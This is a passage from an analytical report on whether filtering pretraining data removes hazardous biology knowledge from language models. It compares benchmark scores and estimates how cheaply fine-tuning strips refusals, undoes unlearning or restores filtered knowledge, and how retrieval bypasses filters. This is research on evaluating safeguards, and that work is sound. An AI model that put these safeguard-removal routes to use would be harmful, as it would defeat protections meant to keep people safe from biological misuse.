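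General ability can also hide the effect of a filter. Many HPCT questions ask a model to troubleshoot an experiment, and a model that reasons well can sometimes work out the answer from general principles of cell culture or genetics. GPT-5.5 showed this kind of ability when SecureBio's scientists gave it a set of samples and a research aim. The experiments it proposed largely matched those in a follow-up study that had not yet been published.

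The other 12 models are also an uncertain baseline, because some of them may have undisclosed filters. If half did, a filtered model could look typical.

### Separating pathogen knowledge from general biology

One way to allow for general ability is to compare each model with itself. MBCT, on routine methods, and HPCT, on dangerous pathogens, have the same format and scoring rule, so a generally weak model should do badly on both. A filter aimed at pathogens should lower the HPCT score more. The useful quantity is therefore:

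difference = HPCT score − MBCT score

The sign of the difference means little on its own, because one test may be harder than the other. The important question is whether the difference is lower for a filtered model than for models without a filter. Reflection's written findings state both scores exactly for three models, and the ranges it gives set bounds for the rest.

| Model | MBCT | HPCT | Difference in points |
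|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 48.5 | 61.0 | +12.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 59.0 | 60.0 | +1.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.3 | 60.0 | +0.7 |
| Median of the 13 models | | | Between +0.6 and +8.9 |
| **gpt-oss-120b (documented filter)** | 43.2 to 52.3 | 48.3 to 60.0 | Between −4.0 and +16.8 |

The limits for gpt-oss-120b combine its lowest possible score on one test with its highest possible score on the other:

48.3 − 52.3 = −4.0 and 60.0 − 43.2 = +16.8

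The median difference is between 0.6 and 8.9 points. Five models scored between 51.8% and 52.3% on MBCT and no more than 60.7% on HPCT, so their differences are at most 8.9 points. The same is true of Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. That makes seven of the 13 models, so the median can't be higher than 8.9 points. Another five models scored 47.7% or less on MBCT and at least 48.3% on HPCT, so their differences are at least 0.6 points. The same is true of Beam, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. That makes eight models, so the median can't be lower than 0.6 points.

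These figures are too imprecise to show whether gpt-oss-120b scores below the median model, since it could be anywhere from 13 points below to 16 points above. But they rule out a large pathogen-specific gap, because gpt-oss-120b's HPCT score is at most four points lower than its MBCT score. If OpenAI's filter had left the model competent at routine biology but largely ignorant of dangerous pathogens, the gap would be much bigger.

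The HPCT range supports a similar conclusion about the size of the loss. Suppose, generously, that an unfiltered gpt-oss-120b would have equalled Beam's 61%. Its actual score was at least 48.3%, so the filter cost it at most

(61.0 − 48.3) ÷ 61.0 ≈ 21%

of its score. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 46% of a small model's above-chance score on WMDP-Bio. A loss of that proportion would have left gpt-oss-120b at about 33% on HPCT, close to the human reference. No model in the comparison scored anywhere near that low. This doesn't mean that OpenAI built a poor filter. It may have aimed at a narrower set of documents, and O'Brien and colleagues matched their filter unusually closely to the test they used.

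Exact scores for all 13 models would narrow the ranges but wouldn't make the calculation conclusive. The three models with exact figures already differ by almost 12 points, and none has a documented biology filter. Beam's large positive difference comes partly from its mediocre MBCT score, and Reflection doesn't explain why Beam does so much better on pathogens. If models without a known filter vary this much, a filtered model's difference would have to be very unusual before anyone could attribute it to the filter.

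Sampling error adds to the problem. The standard error is about 5 points for HPCT and 3.5 for the 200 questions of MBCT, so for one model's difference it is

√(4.9² + 3.5²) ≈ 6.0 points

Some of this error cancels when two models answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. The remaining error could still hide an effect of a few points.

MBCT is also an imperfect control. OpenAI's cuts to the biology datasets for gpt-oss probably reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary biology too, and subtracting one score from the other hides any loss that is equal on both tests. A broad filter that removed a lot of ordinary molecular biology would have the same effect. Refusals have the opposite effect, because a model is more likely to refuse on HPCT than on MBCT. GPT-5.4's 35% refusal rate on HPCT would have lowered its difference by more than 20 points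 without any change in its knowledge.

The calculation is more useful when one evaluator follows a single developer's models over time. SecureBio's scores for the pre-release GPT-5.5 give a difference of 64.7 − 56.2 = +8.5 points, and the model refused only 0.1% of HPCT questions. If OpenAI's next model scored higher on MBCT but much lower on HPCT, again with almost no refusals, filtering or unlearning would be a plausible explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's results weakly resemble this pattern, because it beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on VCT, MBCT and WCB but not on HPCT. However, the highest earlier HPCT score may come from a model that answered only part of the test, and GPT-5.6 Sol still outscored every human expert on HPCT.

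### High virology scores from a developer that has filtered

OpenAI has used CBRN filters since GPT-4o, yet its models have kept improving at virology. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3, released in 2025, scored 43.8% on VCT, compared with 22.1% for virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. GPT-5.5 then reached 52.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 54%. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smallest, as having High capability in biological and chemical risk under its safety framework.

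OpenAI has not confirmed that it used the filters for o3, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. If it didn't, their high scores are unsurprising and are not evidence about how well filtering works. gpt-oss-120b is a better test case because OpenAI documents its filter. The model scored at least 48.3% on HPCT, which shows that a model trained with a CBRN filter can still outperform the typical expert on written questions about dangerous pathogens.

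Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's filter was very narrow, which none of these four tests can detect. VCT leaves out openly hazardous material, so a filter that removed only documents about making or spreading biological weapons would leave most of the knowledge VCT tests. The model could then keep its VCT score while losing what OpenAI wanted to remove. HPCT is closer to that material, but it also tests laboratory methods rather than weapons.

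A narrow filter of this kind might still be worthwhile, because it could remove rare details that a novice would struggle to find elsewhere and would do little harm to legitimate virology. But it would leave the practical skills that VCT measures, which a person would also need to misuse a virus. Whether the filter makes the model much safer depends on whether the details or the skills are harder to get without the model, which VCT doesn't measure.

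The filter might also have targeted practical virology but missed too much of it. Papers on viral genetics and cell culture are spread across the scientific literature, and OpenAI trains on much of it. Unfiltered text in later training could have restored some of the knowledge, and strong reasoning could have filled some of the remaining gaps. Any of these would produce the same high score as a narrow filter that worked perfectly, or no filter.

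A low virology score would be almost as ambiguous, because a small model, a badly chosen setting or a high refusal rate could each produce one. To find out what a filter did, an evaluator would need two versions of the same model, one trained with the filter and one without. Failing that, the evaluator would need at least a version without learned refusals and a private set of questions on the material that the developer says it removed. OpenAI gave SecureBio a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this kind of access is possible. Reflection had no railfree version of gpt-oss-120b for its comparison.

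## How much fine-tuning brings the removed knowledge back?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so its developer needs to know how it scores after adversarial fine-tuning as well as before. This helps show whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed. If a model answers biology questions well after a few minutes of extra training, it probably had the knowledge all along, because learning it from scratch would take much more text.

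Researchers usually measure fine-tuning in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and the training program adjusts the weights once. The number of steps an attacker needs depends mostly on whether the developer trained the model to refuse, applied unlearning, or filtered the pretraining data.

### Removing refusals

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, evaluated several open-weight models and found them quite comparable in capability to frontier models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors. She gives no price and names no models, so her account supports the general conclusion that safeguards are easy to remove, but not a cost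 estimate for any particular model.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured the effect of fine-tuning on OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b. After some further reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question. After the full attack, which also included training in biology, the model did better than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

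The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, is more doubtful about the largest models. It describes removing a frontier-scale model's ability to refuse as uncertain, and warns that the process can often degrade the model. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's result, because Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's training software and a medium-sized model, and an amateur working on a model several times larger could easily do some damage. But most attackers would not have to do this work themselves, since Wallace and colleagues note that other people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

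### Restoring unlearned knowledge

By 2024, researchers had good evidence that fine-tuning could reverse unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024) asked whether unlearning methods remove information from a model's weights at all, and Łucki and colleagues (2024) examined the methods from an attacker's point of view. O'Brien and colleagues cite both among studies showing that fine-tuning can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps, sometimes fewer.

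Most of the lost accuracy can return in that time. In the tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, attacks of mostly 500 steps raised an RMU model's WMDP-Bio score from 31.2% to 64.9%, against 70.5% for the unprotected model. They therefore recovered

(64.9 − 31.2) ÷ (70.5 − 31.2) ≈ 86%

of what unlearning had taken away. For TAR, the method that Tamirisa and colleagues designed to resist tampering, the same calculation gives about 17%. Later researchers had less success with TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their own experiments because it was expensive and delicate, and because two other teams had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

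They instead chose circuit breaking, which had resisted tampering best in an earlier comparison. Like RMU, it scrambles a model's internal activity when the model processes hazardous text. In one version, the researchers also disturbed the model's activations during training to make the safeguard harder to break. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking was about as effective as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

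Its protection disappeared quickly under fine-tuning, even on text unrelated to biology. Companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they could remove the safeguard without meaning to or noticing. The same fine-tuning on unrelated text did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

O'Brien and colleagues quote an explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" that makes them seem to have changed, and a little more fine-tuning can remove it. This fits the fast relearning of Korean in Lee and colleagues' experiment (2025) and the GRAM researchers' similar result for unlearning in 2026.

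### Restoring filtered knowledge

A filtered model has no added safeguard to strip out, so an attacker has to teach it the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on scientific text containing biothreat proxy knowledge for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout, and that filtering outlasted circuit breaking by more than a factor of ten. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which took part in the work, likewise describes filtering as "over 10x more effective" than defences added after training.

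It is less clear how much protection remained at the end. O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores during the attack, but their discussion doesn't quantify the final gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same experiment differently. They say recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps, which implies that little or no gap was left.

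The two teams agree that the filtered models relearned slowly but disagree about how much they had relearned by the end. Without a figure for the final gap, a regulator should probably treat 10,000 steps as the point where the protection may have been running out, rather than as an amount of training it easily withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues took the attack's training text from the same collection of papers that had shaped their filter, so they were teaching the models almost exactly what the filter had removed. That made the attack a demanding test, since a real attacker might not have such closely matched text. But they acknowledge that a different kind of attack could work better than theirs. In one of their tests, an attack that interfered with the models' activations instead of training the models was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, though not when the answer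 options were hidden. They suspect that this attack taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than biology.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected better against that attack, but it improved resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, if at all. O'Brien and colleagues also found that training filtered models on false biology seemed to slow relearning a little, but they saw no convincing advantage over filtering alone.

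### How much is 300 million tokens?

Three hundred million tokens is a lot of reading for a person but very little for a language model. O'Brien and colleagues had trained each model on 550 billion tokens, so the attack added

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

or about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. It was also tiny compared with what the filter had removed. The strong filter deleted 8.42% of the pretraining documents, which would be about 42 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. The attack used less than 1% of that amount. Most of the deleted text was probably harmless, so an attacker who knows what to look for doesn't have to put it all back.

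The computation was cheap too. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one attack run cost about $50, while an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200. The estimates may differ because O'Brien and colleagues say that their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, which could mean all four runs together or each run. At $5 per chip-hour, a run cost roughly $45 if the 17 hours covers all four (about nine chip-hours each) and $170 if it describes each one (34 chip-hours).

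O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost, so they don't claim that 10,000 steps is a high barrier. They expect the training text to be harder to obtain. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute.

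That figure probably overstates an attacker's costs, because it includes writing and checking thousands of exam questions. The attacker would still need enough expertise to recognise useful documents, and people with that expertise may need the model less. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody understands well how the effort spent collecting documents affects the attack's success. This gap matters because most of the protection may come from the difficulty of finding the text.

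### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing, enough to train the model much further but not to build a comparable one from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software to train gpt-oss-120b to comply with dangerous requests, search the web more effectively and solve biology problems, a process they call malicious fine-tuning.

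They compared the result with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse, and with three leading open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The first four tests in the table were OpenAI's internal evaluations. SecureBio helped run its own four tests (VCT, HPCT, MBCT and WCB).

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
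|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Diagnosing failed experiments | Lower | Clearly higher |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |

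OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High either. Wallace and colleagues found that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

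The table probably overstates gpt-oss's advantage over other open models, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss. An attacker could have improved the others too. The comparison is also from August 2025, and open models have improved since.

The comparison with o3 is harder to judge. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods and noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was the test of finding errors in protocols, so that test seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. At METR's urging, OpenAI checked the test more carefully and found that an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI also added a training dataset aimed at the same skill, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss still scored below the experts.

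METR was less satisfied with how OpenAI defines High. It asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close the fine-tuned model came to High. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including at least part of all six that METR considered urgent. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

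OpenAI still did more than most developers of open models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation approaches the paper proposes for the particular risks of open weights, and most met none.

### Why the gpt-oss study does not isolate the filter

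Wallace and colleagues measured how capable gpt-oss becomes after an attacker modifies it, which is what a release decision depends on. They started with the model much as an attacker would find it, including any gaps the filter left in its knowledge, and tried to make it as capable as possible. To learn what the filter contributed, they would have needed to run the same attack on a second gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data, but they report no such model.

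Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the attack's gains in biology to removing refusals, which reveals knowledge the model already had, and to the web browser, which lets the model look up what it doesn't know. So these gains don't measure how much of the filtered material the model relearned either.

They also didn't train the model on the documents that the filter had removed, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made it more capable. OpenAI was the only party that certainly had those documents. Its result therefore shows the worst case if an attacker improves the model through reinforcement learning, but not necessarily if the attacker can also reassemble the removed documents.

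The comparison that Wallace and colleagues present under filtering tests the cut to gpt-oss's biology datasets, not the CBRN filter. OpenAI had not made this cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better at biology. After they removed both models' refusals, the two performed about equally. The researchers suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little from quickly training gpt-oss on more biology text.

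That inference is reasonable for ordinary biology, since if removing half of a model's biology text didn't make it noticeably worse, restoring the text probably wouldn't improve it much. The inference is weaker for hazardous biology, because a model can still learn a fact when fifty of the hundred documents containing it are removed, but a good filter is meant to remove all hundred. Training on those documents might teach the model something new, and Wallace and colleagues did not test this.

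### Protein models with and without filtering

Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison in October 2026, though with models trained on proteins instead of text. Their team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and SecureBio. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, much as a text model learns to predict words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights, and their preferred safeguard has been to filter viral data out of the training data.

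The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on a full collection of proteins and others on versions without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for non-viral mutations.

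The loss was uneven, however. Retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the loss in sequence prediction at the largest model size, and they were the only viral family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation prediction got worse. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance there had further to fall. For some other families, filtering made almost no difference to mutation prediction. A developer who looked only at the average would overestimate how well the filter covered those families.

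Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had filtered out, and recorded when each model caught up with an unfiltered one of the same size. The table shows the computation this took, in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and its approximate cost at their assumed price of $4 per chip-hour.

| Model size | Computation to restore sequence prediction | Cost | Cost to restore mutation prediction |
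|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million weights | Under 0.04 | Under $1 | No clear loss to restore |
| 150 million weights | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 | No clear loss to restore |
| 650 million weights | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion weights | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Even the largest model recovered its performance on viral proteins with less than $80 of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but they lost at most about a tenth of what they regained on viral ones. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is selective and moderately effective, but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the right data.

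Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact amount of fine-tuning needed is uncertain, but it rises too steeply with model size to be due to chance. Larger models learned faster from each step of fine-tuning, but filtering had also left them further behind, so they needed more text to catch up. The researchers think the amount of fine-tuning needed could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

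Earlier work on biological models had suggested the same, but not conclusively. The training data for Evo 2, an open genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Scale AI and its academic partners reported that harmful knowledge may persist in such models despite the filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. Another team improved some of Evo 2's abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so the team could not say how much of the lost ability it had restored.

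### Why proteins and text may give different results

The most important difference is probably how easily an attacker can get the removed data. Public databases hold most of the relevant protein sequences and label them by species, so an attacker can download almost exactly what the developer filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of finding data out of their estimates for this reason, and caution that leaving it out may not be reasonable for other kinds of model. Hazardous knowledge in text is scattered across papers, books and websites, and the useful documents aren't labelled.

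The two teams also measured recovery differently. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned protein models on viral sequences and tested them largely on predicting viral sequences, so the training closely resembled the test. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned language models on scientific papers but tested them with exam questions. A language model may get better at predicting the wording of a paper long before it can use the facts to answer a question, which would make recovery look slower in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

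Protein data is easier to filter cleanly than text. A developer can use a protein's species and its similarity to other proteins to decide what to remove, whereas a text filter has to judge what each document is about. The protein models also learned mostly family by family. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those and stayed about as good at the rest. Hazardous biology in text overlaps much more with ordinary biology, so a filtered language model may retain related knowledge that helps it relearn what was removed. That would make the removed knowledge easier to restore in language models than in protein models.

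The protein results also point to a possible weakness that O'Brien and colleagues did not find in their language models. Further training on permitted, non-viral data closed 63% of the filtered protein model's original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which kept a clear lead. The extra training taught the models to predict the effects of mutations in general, which helps with viruses too. The harmless text that O'Brien and colleagues used was unrelated to biology, so it is an open question whether a filtered language model would recover more from extra training in permitted biology.

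Restoring the protein models cost little money because they were small, but it took up to 1.4 billion tokens. That is about 0.4% of the 315 billion tokens in their pretraining, and roughly eight times the share that O'Brien and colleagues used.

### Who could afford it

For a research model of 7 billion weights, computation is hardly an obstacle. At Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of $50 for 10,000 steps, the 500 steps that undo most unlearning would cost

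500 ÷ 10,000 × $50 = $2.50

and restoring filtered knowledge might cost between $50 and a few hundred dollars. Many students could pay for either.

Commercial models are much larger, and the computation for each token rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights a model uses. Training a model 100 times the size on the same 305 million tokens would therefore cost about $5,000 to $20,000, which a criminal group or a small company could afford. The evidence conflicts on whether a larger model would need more or less text. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery rose with size, but they note that Rathi and Radford found the opposite in small language models. Nobody has published this measurement for a filtered language model of commercial size.

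Lack of skill is a further barrier, though it may not last. Maiwald and colleagues note that some actors may not currently know how to fine-tune a language model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists help with removing safeguards from open biological models among the ways language models affect biosecurity. GovAI describes filtering as slowing or deterring adversaries rather than blocking them.

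Only one capable person has to succeed, because anyone can copy and share the restored weights. That person need not intend harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains an open model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. OpenAI left this possibility out of its gpt-oss study because it assumed an attacker with fewer resources.

Filtering is therefore most likely to stop people with little money, skill or knowledge of biology, as long as nobody else has fine-tuned the model for them. Guerra similarly says that safeguards in general might stop a lone actor but won't by themselves slow down a sophisticated state with a bioweapons programme. Such a state could easily pay for the computation and would already employ people who know which documents to use.

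### Closed models

Fine-tuning is a much smaller threat to a closed model, because attackers do not have the weights. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, it can inspect the customer's data, test the resulting model, keep its classifiers running and withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Someone who wants biological knowledge from a closed model is more likely to look for a jailbreak, and filtering the training data helps against that even if fine-tuning could quickly reverse its effect.

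Guerra points out that closed models can be tampered with too. A thief who copied the weights could fine-tune them like an open model's, and filtering the training data would delay the thief longer than unlearning or refusal training would. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer can run fine-tuning tests in private, before anything goes wrong, to check its claim that a closed model lacks dangerous knowledge. Strong resistance to many kinds of tampering is good evidence that the claim is true.

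## Can retrieved documents replace the missing knowledge?

Instead of retraining a filtered model, a user may be able to supply the missing knowledge by pasting a paper into the prompt or letting the model search the web, which researchers call retrieval. Retrieval requires no special chips or skill in training models, and it works on both closed and open models. But it doesn't change the weights, so the model lacks the knowledge again at the start of the next conversation.

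### Why a model can use facts it never learned

Suppose a developer has filtered every document about backgammon out of a model's training data. If a user asks how many pieces each player starts with, the model can only guess. But if the user pastes in the rules, the model can find the right sentence and answer "fifteen", because it learned how to find answers in a passage from text on other subjects. It may also work out odds that the rules don't mention, because it learned probability from other text.

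*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that this limits every method of removing knowledge, even a perfect one. It imagines a model that defines a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer can remove the idea of a tiger, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, so a user can restore the idea by describing a tiger. Removing those features too would damage what the model knows about zebras. The paper concludes that developers must also screen what users ask and what the model answers.

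The argument rests on examples rather than experiments, and one example, a tiger, is much easier to describe than a laboratory procedure. For biology, the argument's strength depends on how much a filtered model must be told before it can give useful help.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their own filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biothreat proxy papers, taken from the collection they had used to develop their filter. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions closed-book, without the abstract, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

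In the closed-book condition, the filtered model scored close to chance. With the abstract, it did almost as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues show the scores as bars without exact figures, so the size of the remaining gap can't be stated precisely. They suggest that a small gap remained because a model does best when it can combine a document with what it already knows.

This is good evidence that filtering doesn't stop a model from reading about the filtered subject, but it is weaker evidence about real misuse. The model always received the right abstract, with no misleading or contradictory text, which O'Brien and colleagues compare to a search tool that never fails. The questions were also meant to be trivial with the abstract, so the open-book score mostly measures reading comprehension and would be about the same for any two models that read competently. A task that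 required combining several papers, or noticing that a published method wouldn't work with the equipment at hand, might show a wider gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

The small size of these research models has the opposite effect. Current commercial models are far better at reading comprehension, so a filtered version of one would probably use the same documents more effectively.

### Unlearned models can lose the ability to read

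Some unlearning methods damage both a model's memory and its ability to use documents. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) taught two small models invented author profiles, then tested six methods of removing them. They asked about the profiles with and without the correct information in the prompt. After RMU, Gemma-2B-IT scored almost zero even when the prompt contained the answer, and in one example it produced only a string of repeated syllables. Even the least damaging method lowered that model's score with the information provided by about 15%.

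Peng and colleagues treat this as a defect because they are concerned with private or copyrighted text that a user may legitimately supply again. They added a term to the training objective that rewards correct use of supplied text. For three of the methods, the added term raised the average open-book score on Gemma-2B-IT from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1, and the model remained about as bad at recalling the profiles without that text.

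For hazardous biology, the defect could be an advantage, because a model that can't process text on a subject can't use a retrieved document about it. But dangerous biology is harder to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge than invented authors are, so the model might also become worse at using ordinary biology papers.

### Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues obtained this advantage in biology by applying circuit breaking to their filtered models. As they describe it, the method trains small sets of additional weights at six layers of the model. The training keeps the activations for ordinary text close to what they were, but pushes those for hazardous text in a direction unrelated to the original one, so later layers lose the information they need. The disruption depends on what the model is processing, so it occurs whether the hazardous information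 comes from the weights or from the prompt.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked on the open-book test, where the models tended not to answer correctly even when given the abstract. The combination also worked better than filtering alone when the prompt contained 16 example questions with their answers.

According to EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the public description of the models, adding circuit breaking to the strongly filtered model somewhat reduced its general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 43.2% to 39.5%, and its score on a common-sense test called HellaSwag fell from 55.9% to 48.0%. A version that also disturbed the model's activations during training lowered the MMLU score only to 42.1% and did not lower the HellaSwag score. Biologists would probably lose more than these averages suggest, because a filtered model can still help a virologist understand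 a paper, and circuit breaking is meant to prevent that.

Every defence also failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biothreat proxy text and then gave them the abstracts. An attacker with an open-weight model can therefore disable the circuit breaking, which takes little training, and supply documents instead of slowly reteaching the whole subject. Users of a closed model can't change its weights, so the combination of filtering and circuit breaking should last longer there.

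### The argument from search agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, so it can plan a search, read the results and search again. Anthropic's Jerry Wei expects filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research this way. A filter affects only what a model remembers. As agents get better at finding and reading documents, their answers depend less on memory and more on skills that the filter leaves intact. Filtering could therefore lose value each year even if the filters improve.

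One can further argue that filtering training data adds nothing when a developer's agents can search. The developer already needs a safeguard, such as a monitoring classifier, to stop the agents from looking up hazardous material. If the classifier works, it should also catch dangerous answers that the model gives from memory. If it fails, the agent finds the material even though it was filtered from the training data.

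This conclusion assumes that a classifier either always works or always fails, but real classifiers catch only some attempts. A filter that forces an agent to search gives the classifier more chances to detect an attempt, so it could still reduce the number that succeed.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises the related possibility that agents might help people re-create or restore abilities that developers filtered out of specialised biological models, for example through fine-tuning. An agent could then weaken another model's filter as well as get around its own. The Forum bases this concern on conversations with experts.

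O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. In the 2026 study of computer tasks that Chan and colleagues cite, novices with a language model did far better than novices with only the internet, which gives some reason to doubt that the model adds little. But the study did not separate the benefit of what the models had learned in training from the benefit of their ability to find and explain documents, and a filter would reduce only the former.

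### Finding the right document

Retrieval can only replace missing knowledge if the right document exists and the agent finds it. Direct evidence from outside biology shows that models with web search often fail at this. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful pages. On the hardest set, models such as GPT-4.1 scored close to zero. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes other tests in which most errors arose in retrieval, and 32.7% of errors came from pages that were on the right topic but whose details did not answer the question.

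These results are for older models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, and current agents probably search better. The obstacle also disappears if the user finds the paper and gives it to the model. It therefore protects best against people who know too little to do their own search. Developers most want to keep these same people from getting expert help.

### Practical knowledge that is hard to look up

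Much of what a biologist knows about failed experiments is scattered across protocols, forum threads and conversations, and some of it was never written down, so no single document can supply it. The Virology Capabilities Test offers some indirect support for this. Virologists did poorly on it even with internet access, so the answers must be hard to look up. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists. It may have picked up fragments from many sources in training, in which case a few searches would be a poor substitute for what a thorough filter removed.

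That is an inference, because o3 may also have reasoned its way to many of the answers, and a filtered model could do the same. The comparison did not include a filtered model with search. The point also doesn't apply to unwritten knowledge, which is missing from training text whether or not the developer filters it.

### Knowing what to search for

A model with no background in a subject may not know which terms to search for, or recognise the important paper when it appears. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports indirect evidence for this from an analysis of agents' web searches. More than half of the agents' queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from pages it had already found. When the agents found relevant evidence, they used it less than a third of the time.

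If agents rely this heavily on what they already believe, a filter that removes their background knowledge should also make them worse at searching. This is conjecture for now, because that study didn't test biology or a filtered model. Even if it is correct, an agent could easily get around the problem by finding a review article, which can introduce a field's vocabulary and main papers in a few pages and help the agent plan better searches. Filters are also meant to leave ordinary biology in the model, which would give it a place to start.

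### Monitoring and controlled access

When a filtered model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can see what it searches for. The Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring agents differently from chatbots, because warning signs may be spread across searches, code and data access instead of a single exchange. The Forum gives no figures for how much hazardous research such monitoring would catch.

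The benefit is also limited to hosted services. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, with a folder of downloaded papers, leaves no record for the developer or a search company to inspect. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser in its own attack on the model, partly because an attacker could add one too.

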